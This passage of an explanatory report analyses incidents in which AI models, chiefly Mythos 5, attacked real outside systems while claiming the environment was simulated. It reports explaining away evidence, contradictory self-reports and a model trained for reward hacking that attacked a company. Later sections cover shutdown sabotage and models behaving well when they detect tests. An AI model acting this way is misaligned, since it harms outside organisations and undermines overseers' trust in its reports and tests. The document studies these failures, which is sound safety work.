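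The count of incidents also rose to four. The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in that set in August, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system

Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in a single run. Early on, it noticed signs that it was on the real internet and wrote that its plan would not be acceptable if the target were real. In the same passage, it decided it was probably in a simulation. It never systematically tested this conclusion, and it later explained away new evidence as realistic detail.

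One possible reason is that the model simply couldn't tell the difference. To check, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly said so in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address the question for 27%. (Three out of 1,880 would be 0.2%, so these percentages must refer to a smaller set of actions.)

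The comparison shows that Mythos 5 had the knowledge to recognise the evidence, but probably exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, whereas the original model was not prompted to consider this. The copies also saw the results without the original instructions, which ruled out internet access. Given those instructions, a model would reasonably need more evidence before concluding that a system was real.

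Even so, accumulating evidence should eventually outweigh an instruction. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance that the internet is real, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent signs:

odds = (1/99) × 2⁷ = 128/99

That is a probability of about 56%. The signs in the transcript were not independent, since a good simulation would reproduce many of them at once, but they should still have raised the model's estimate.

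By contrast, Mythos 5's answers became less likely to acknowledge a possible real-world impact. Anthropic cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled the replies. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of the replies acknowledged a possible impact. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model carried out the plan.

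The replies also changed abruptly when the software condensed the earlier transcript to save space. Acknowledgements fell to near zero after the first condensation and jumped to about 40% after the second. The outside world had not changed at those moments, so the model's stated belief apparently depended on how its history appeared in the context.

The wording of the question also affected the model's answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of replies when told that the reply was a private note and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and asserted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of one belief. They may not reflect any settled belief, which is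 a reason to look at what the model did rather than what it said.

### Changing the transcript and running the model again

Resampling tests a suspected cause by rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript. The researchers first continue the unedited transcript many times to find out how often the action follows. They then edit one thing, such as the evidence the model has just seen, and repeat the process. The effect of the edit is a difference between two rates:

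effect = rate of the action after the edit − rate without the edit

This is change analysis applied to text. Unlike activation patching, it doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's internal calculations.

Anthropic chose two points in the Mythos 5 transcript: action 58, where the model was exploring the systems it could reach, and action 67, where it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers added details that made the environment look more real or more artificial, then let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, the details that made the environment look more real raised the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The edits also made no significant difference to what the model did at action 58.

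If the model had acted only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the action less common. The result is therefore the best evidence against Anthropic's first account. But a model that writes "this might be real" may still think that unlikely, and another edit suggests that its beliefs did matter. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original approach. In 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

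Together, these results fit a model that stops only when it is almost certain of doing harm. The right threshold for stopping depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as with referrals in Yamin and colleagues' triage study, and harming a stranger's systems is much worse than abandoning an exercise. On this reading, Mythos 5 was reckless because its threshold was far too high, and its estimate of the chance of harm was also biased.

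The researchers also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often the model stopped immediately.

| Position of the reminder | Model stopped |
|---|---|
| Last item in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent activity pushes it to continue, and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. Another explanation is that any instruction has less effect as more text follows it. Placing the same amount of unrelated text after the reminder would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the reminder does not mention whether the systems are real, so the model's behavior could change sharply without any new evidence about whether they are.

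Resampling also has weaknesses. The model starts partway through a transcript in which it has already misbehaved, so it may simply continue the pattern. In the longer continuations, another Claude model invented the results of each action. Language models also graded the outcomes. Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

### Readings of the model's activations

Interpretability played a smaller part in this investigation than in the cases of language switching and false tool reports. Anthropic used it to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down.

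One tool measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. It registered words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The model's written text contained no such hedging.

The researchers also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation, the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. One described a real, funded digital wallet while the model was writing about a simulated one.

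These descriptions may include invented details, and the 19% has no baseline. An NLA might describe an ordinary-looking payment page as real even in a fully simulated exercise. Running the NLA on such exercises would show how often this happens. Without that rate, it is unclear whether the descriptions reflect a hidden doubt or the page's realistic appearance.

In 103 of Mythos 5's 2,430 replies to the follow-up questions (4%), the descriptions showed repeated signs of rationalisation. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be innocent, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the descriptions may simply have summarised it.

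For the internal research model, Anthropic did try a control. It found the same signal in 10 of 210 replies where the model said it would not attack a real system but then carried on, and in none where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The second group may have been small, since only 15 replies to the main question fell outside the 210. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 would contain no signal about half the time by chance.

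Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive on its own. It trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them, but that experience doesn't make the answers accurate, as the first account showed. The resampling results deserve more weight because they record what the model did when the researchers changed something.

### The same failure for different reasons

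The two other incidents that Anthropic studied closely looked similar from outside, but resampling pointed to different explanations.

Opus 4.7 openly recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because its name was nearly identical to the fictional target's and the exercise network could reach it. Evidence about permission affected the model's behaviour much more than evidence that the company was real. When researchers inserted a record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of continuations in which the model engaged with the company's system fell only from about 69% to 67%. A notice on the system that access was not permitted lowered the share to about 23%, and in nearly all of those continuations the model read without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero.

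The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy treated 66% of it that way. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

The model did eventually recognise a real company and stop. In July, Anthropic had cited this as a hopeful sign, since the newest of the three models had behaved best, although it warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents. Resampling from that moment undercut the comparison. Within ten further actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of continuations. If every ten actions gave it a fresh and independent 5.5% chance, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions:

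1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ = 0.43

Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they are strongly linked, a model that fails to stop at first may continue indefinitely.

A further experiment showed that the exercise itself contributed to the incident. The model's intended target had shut down after 24 hours, which made the task impossible. When researchers added an instruction telling the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every continuation within four turns of losing the target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also lost its target. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Anthropic has not studied that incident in the same depth.

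### Searching the training for an origin

Anthropic then looked for the cause of the biased reasoning, which it had found especially worrying in Mythos 5. The obvious candidate was reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. If those rewards had encouraged biased reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on.

The researchers used a language model to find training episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. In Mythos 5, the rate was 3.4% early in this stage, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% near the end. It did not rise appreciably in any of the four other models tested either. These cases were also milder. The model reasoned that the tests would not check for a violation in 42% of them, and argued that the situation was not real in only 0.5%.

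A closer match appeared in tasks that involved operating websites and applications. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable, and the model sometimes guessed passwords or made up financial details, on the grounds that it was in a simulation. This happened in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes overall. In the task families where it was concentrated, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% later.

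In those tasks the model was right, because the websites were mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in artificial environments may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. A falling rate of bad behaviour doesn't rule this out. A model could learn to expect simulations from thousands of episodes in which it behaved well, and a search for misconduct would not flag them. The flawed tasks could also have rewarded some bad episodes even as the overall rate fell. Anthropic could test the influence of the flawed tasks by training copies of the model with and without them, but it reports no such experiment.

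Another suspected cause is reward hacking, or earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to do this. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, that version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did. This shows that reward hacking can lead to such attacks, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking explains much of the difference between models in how often they try to escape a restricted environment.

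Biased reasoning may be only part of the explanation. Anthropic scored it from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios, running each one five times. In a separate simulation of the incidents, Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action. The scores below are approximate.

| Model | Mean score for biased reasoning | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
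| Opus 4.7 | 4.5–4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.5–4.7 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 4 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 33% |

Mythos 5 had a slightly better score than Opus 4.7 but acted harmfully almost four times as often. The two newest models had much better scores than Opus 4.7 but acted harmfully somewhat more often. Differences in ability may explain some of this, since a weaker model may fail to carry out a harmful plan. Even so, something besides the measured bias must have made Mythos 5 unusual.

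### Why the remedy does not identify the cause

The most direct evidence about training comes from a fork, in which researchers continue training one partly trained model in two ways. One branch became the released Mythos 5. The other received more alignment exercises. In such exercises, a legitimate obstacle may make a task impossible, and training rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

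| Model | Mean score for biased reasoning | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fork | 5.2 | 6 |
| With more alignment exercises | 2.8 | 2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |

When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few such exercises and tried the model with and without them. It worried that they might make the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version. It now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

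That conclusion is about how to reduce the bias. The mean score was already 5.2 before the two branches separated, so the choice between them could not have created the bias. Training then lowered the score by 2.4 points with the extra exercises and by 1.1 without them, so omitting them left more of the existing bias in place.

The improvement also doesn't show where that tendency came from. Exercises that reward stopping could lower the score whether the tendency came from flawed tasks, an assumption that every environment is simulated, or something absorbed in pretraining. Telling these explanations apart would take an experiment for which they predict different results, such as removing the flawed tasks and changing nothing else.

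The branches may also have differed in a second way. The version of Mythos 5 without the exercises was trained with new rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and Anthropic does not state whether the other branch had them too. Such a difference could have affected the result, because a model that learns not to ask questions may be more inclined to continue when in doubt.

The omission could still count as one root cause in IEC's sense. Ariane's developers didn't create the overflow by leaving the new trajectory out of the specification, but including it would have exposed the overflow in time. The omission here is comparable only if the extra exercises would have prevented the incident. Anthropic compared the branches on simulated tests of biased reasoning but doesn't report replaying the incident with the improved branch.

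### Inquiries from outside Anthropic

Anthropic investigated its own models and its own training decisions, so outside scrutiny matters. It signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR was to have wide access to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In August 2026, it had already published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry into the OpenAI incident.

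In a separate incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. No configuration error was involved, so this kind of conduct can occur without one.

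AISI was more cautious at first about the model's beliefs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. In October, AISI (2026) published its own inquiry into how alignment failures had contributed, separate from its work on securing the test environment.

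XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. If the models detected the tests, their better results would be weak evidence of how they would act in a real incident.

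### The incidents against the five checks

Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause of the incidents. In the terms used for Ariane, the model's action was the last link before the unauthorised access, and the configuration error was an earlier condition that made it possible. The checks give different results for the open connection and for the model's conduct.

*Reproduction* of the conduct is good. In a simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs. But the automated tester running the simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the rate in an ordinary exercise is probably lower. Mythos 5 was also right whenever it decided that the environment was simulated, so the simulation is an imperfect test of a model that mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

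The fresh copies make it unlikely that Mythos 5 lacked the knowledge to recognise a real system. Resampling is also evidence that an innocent mistake wasn't the whole explanation. It doesn't show how much of the conduct came from a high threshold for stopping, momentum, or instructions having less effect over time.

The internet connection meets the *causal test* by simple argument, because the model could not have reached the outside systems without it. Experiments on the model's conduct identified conditions in the context that control it. A recent reminder or a plain statement that the system was real usually stopped Mythos 5, but weaker signs did not. No comparable experiment altered an internal feature, so the activation readings show only correlations.

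Anthropic traced the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner. Neither side caught the misunderstanding because they had not checked every route to the internet or monitored the runs closely enough. Anthropic did not find a similar origin for the models' conduct.

The two causes also need different tests of recurrence. After the incidents, Anthropic introduced monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and set new requirements for partners (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). These measures could prevent another incident even if the models' tendencies stay the same.

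The tendencies are weaker in newer models but have not disappeared. When Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But at a similar point in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. Both newer models still took severely harmful actions in nearly a third of the simulated runs, always after stating that the environment was not real.

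## How often interpretability diagnoses are right when they can be checked

Anthropic's tools suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it never wrote down, but nobody could check this, because there is no independent record of what the model believed. To learn how reliable such readings are, researchers need many odd behaviours whose causes they can test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected such behaviours with an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

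### Predicting the effect of an edit

CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. Another model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then looks for the cause by trying roughly 10 to 15 different edits to the prompt, running the model another 30 times on each edited version and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. Anthropic applied the same change analysis to the Mythos 5 transcript.

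In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. The error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", and in about 57% with the names "upper" and "lower". Removing the rest of the program made little difference. The parameter names had apparently caused the error.

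Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a test of interpretability tools. They took 1,294 claims about Gemma, each predicting that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded the rest. A second agent, the predictor, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true.

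In some runs, the predictor could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The three tools were a natural language autoencoder (NLA), an SAE with labelled features, and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table gives the AUROC for three predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
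|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or with different numbers of tool calls. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

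### Why the tools did not help

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already in the transcript given to the predictor. The predictor still needed evidence linking the two. Karvonen and colleagues searched the NLA descriptions for explicit statements that one caused the other, and found them for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001.

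The tools did change the predictor's answers. After reading NLA descriptions, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Weighted by the number of claims of each kind, its overall accuracy fell from about 73.5% to 71.5%.

In one case, a plausible reading of the NLA descriptions led the predictor to the wrong conclusion. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped the behaviour, so Gemma had been copying it. The predictor had concluded that the default didn't matter, because the descriptions were about naming famous streamers and xqc is one.

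The same kinds of tools had helped in Anthropic's auditing game and with some of the AuditBench models. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow training leaves traces of the planted flaw in activations even on unrelated prompts, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The natural behaviours in CHIVE depend on something in the prompt, so nothing stands out in this way.

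The test allowed tools to read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose outcome was being predicted. The result therefore has little bearing on diagnoses supported by ablation or steering, such as the persona features in emergent misalignment. It matters most for the thrashing and language-switching cases, where researchers relied on activation readings without a matching intervention.

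People often defend such tools as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to a cause, including those two. They described each behaviour, without the suggested cause, to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for the five most likely explanations. For language switching, Opus 4.1 ranked mistranslated training data first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 ranked it in its top three in 6 of 10. For thrashing, both models ranked a memorised wrong answer in their top three every time.

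An investigator could therefore probably have identified the same suspected causes without looking inside the model. But the researchers knew the published causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Matching a published cause also doesn't prove a diagnosis right, since Anthropic later broadened its explanation of thrashing.

The blog version of the study, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), gives reasons why the result may not carry over to the investigations in Anthropic's system cards. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. More sophisticated conduct, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation. Those investigations are also often about what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour.

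If an interpretability tool suggests that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction, this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence".

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Researchers who intervene on a network can still reach a convincing but wrong explanation, because several incompatible explanations may pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it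 could check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in the network, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then worked out which logical operations the neurons in each circuit could represent, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, or about 536 per circuit.

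The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. To count as a match, the neurons had to respond correctly when the researchers changed the neurons' values. Even under this stricter test, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

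These are toy networks, and XOR has only four basic input combinations, so a circuit can fairly easily get them all right. A language model's behaviour on thousands of varied prompts would rule out more candidates. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

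Having several explanations for a failure is a problem only when they imply different repairs, as in the fact-editing experiments, where edits worked in layers that tracing had not identified. A circuit that reproduces a failure on its own may not be what causes it in the full model.

A method can find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Some brain regions seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the researchers had not corrected for the many comparisons they made. The paper describes a similar result for BERT with random weights. A probe used the model's activations to predict whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was favourable, and its accuracy was better than chance.

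The untrained network knew nothing about films or opinions. But even random layers turn different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with words like "awful". The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of a network. If the real network scores higher than all B copies, the p-value, the chance of such a result if training made no difference, is

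p = 1 / (B + 1)

With 20 copies this is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. This control would suit the probe in the medical triage study, which may have relied on vocabulary.

### Features that depend on the random seed

When researchers name a feature as a cause, they often take it from a single SAE. SAE training starts from random values, and a different starting point can produce a different set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

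Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in a smaller model. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how often each feature in one SAE reappeared in the others:

reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a similar feature) / 95

Two features counted as similar if the angle between their directions was no more than about 46 degrees. The average rate was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so neither figure is a general rate.

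Removing the unstable features also did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Together, they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, although their individual directions differed.

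This is fairly reassuring for a diagnosis based on a feature with a large causal effect, because such features are more likely to be stable. It is less reassuring for rare behaviour, which contributes little to average measures of damage. Investigators can check a diagnosis by repeating the analysis with a second SAE. The diagnosis of the biography classifier passed this kind of check when researchers turned SHIFT into a benchmark and weakened the gender shortcut using many different SAEs.

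### Other components compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if the rest of the network compensates for its loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports an early example in GPT-2 small. Some attention heads help the model complete a sentence with the right name, and when researchers ablated them, other heads partly compensated.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much later layers compensate when an earlier layer is disrupted, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output for a different prompt. When they replaced the output of attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the score for the model's preferred answer.

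Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads in several families of models. They define it as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score for the correct word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up for 60% of the loss. In real models, self-repair varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

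Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on to repair the damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the signal behind the answer. They then weakened or reversed these neurons' signal by degrees and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed:

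E = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ measures how strongly the rest depends on it. For 68 of the 81 components, γ was reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52 of these, so those 52 components pushed against the main neurons even in the undamaged model.

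Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score for the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If the counterweight depends entirely on the neuron, removing the neuron's signal brings both contributions to zero. The score falls by 3, although the neuron contributed 5. The ablation correctly measures what happens when the signal is missing, but it understates how much the neuron adds in the intact model.

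A small effect from ablation therefore does not rule out a suspected cause. But compensation is usually partial, so it does not explain well why some interventions, such as the SAE edits in the triage study, change nothing.

### Reading the reasoning and editing the prompt

Investigators can sometimes avoid these difficulties by using simpler methods. Palisade Research gave models a simple task and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that, in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. This looked like a possible sign of self-preservation.

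*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines the same scenario using the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal. When the team then stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. This change of wording provided good evidence against self-preservation as the explanation, without any reading of activations.

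Ambiguous instructions may not be the whole explanation for other models. An earlier Palisade post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, reports that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not eliminate it. In the thirteen-model study, models were also less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message, which ambiguity alone doesn't explain. The prompt edit also doesn't explain why training left Gemini inclined to put the task first.

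In 2025 the same DeepMind team largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to choose a task with a measurable result and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's reasoning. It recommends more complex methods only if the simple ones fail.

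The team says it made the change partly because progress had been disappointing. SAEs still reconstruct activations imperfectly, and compensation makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. The team had also expected classifiers built on SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. Samuel Marks had defended SHIFT on similar grounds after the critic showed that deleting gendered words worked about as well.

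The team recommends, among other tasks, predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. This closely resembles the CHIVE test, in which reading the transcript did as well as any of the tools.

### When behaviour cannot be tested

Supporters of internal tools reply that such comparisons favour simple methods. On the forum version of the CHIVE study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a co-author, apparently Marks, wrote that the result had lowered his opinion of the tools' usefulness and reliability. But he expects them to be most valuable where investigators can't learn much from a model's inputs and outputs. For example, a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, and never say so. Changing the prompt to make the situation seem real would settle the question, but it is very hard to build a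 convincing test in which a model has a chance to kill someone.

DeepMind's team cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's measured rate of misalignment dropped to zero, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better than this direction. DeepMind's team warns that it is hard to verify that this kind of steering works by reducing test awareness and not through a side effect.

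A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its reasoning it mentioned the programme's popularity. But *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, and when the CHIVE agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. In future, models may also solve more hard problems without writing out any reasoning.

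If that happens, investigators will learn less from transcripts, and the tools may not provide the missing information. In CHIVE's main tests, the target models had their separate reasoning switched off, and the tools still added nothing. Switching reasoning on in Qwen3-8B raised the transcript-only AUROC from 0.81 to 0.87. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

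Karvonen and colleagues suggest training the tools on CHIVE's experiments, so that they learn to report causes as well as concepts. They have tried similar training on the target models. After training on about 37,000 examples, Qwen3-8B could predict how edits would change its own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 could from the transcript. But a Llama model trained on the same kind of examples about Qwen did equally well, so Qwen had apparently learned how it tends to behave without gaining special insight into its own activations.

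## Comparison with engineering investigations: track record, cost and scale

The five checks come from engineering guides, which give advice on investigating failures but no evidence of how well it works. Researchers have measured parts of the track record of investigations in hospitals, aviation and cloud software, with mixed results. It would therefore be unfair to judge interpretability as if engineers always found the cause and stopped the failure from recurring.

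### Weak remedies in hospitals

Hospitals borrowed root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and since 1997 the body that accredits American hospitals has required it after serious events. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 analyses that one large teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. The hospital's investigators most often proposed training (20% of solutions), changing a procedure (20%) and reminding staff of existing policy (15%). In one case, after a surgical team left a sponge in a patient, they judged the hospital's counting policy effective and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings. Surgeons continued to leave objects in patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed every such case.

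Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard by design. If they can't, they add a guard, and they consider warning people the weakest option. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) rated 760 recommendations from 214 investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals on a similar scale. They classed 2% as strong, 15% as medium and 82% as weak, and 61% were for training and education. The investigators had attributed 46% of the root causes to staff behaviour, such as forgetting a check, often without asking why the staff had acted that way. Kwok and colleagues did not track whether the events recurred.

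*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a cataract operation in which the surgeon implanted the wrong lens. The investigators blamed a failed double check and the presence of two lenses in the room. Their remedies included training, a poster and a new protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens. A year later another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had selected it. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of recommended actions. They still consider the method promising but want trained investigators to replace local teams working to a deadline of 45 or 60 days.

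A Spanish review of 21 studies concluded that root cause analysis helps hospitals identify causes but not prevent recurrence. TapRooT, a company that sells investigation methods, quotes that conclusion on its page *Why Does Healthcare Root Cause Analysis Fail?* *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, another review of hospital investigations, found no agreed way to judge whether a recommendation is effective. Most of this research assesses the remedies without independently checking whether the investigators found the right causes.

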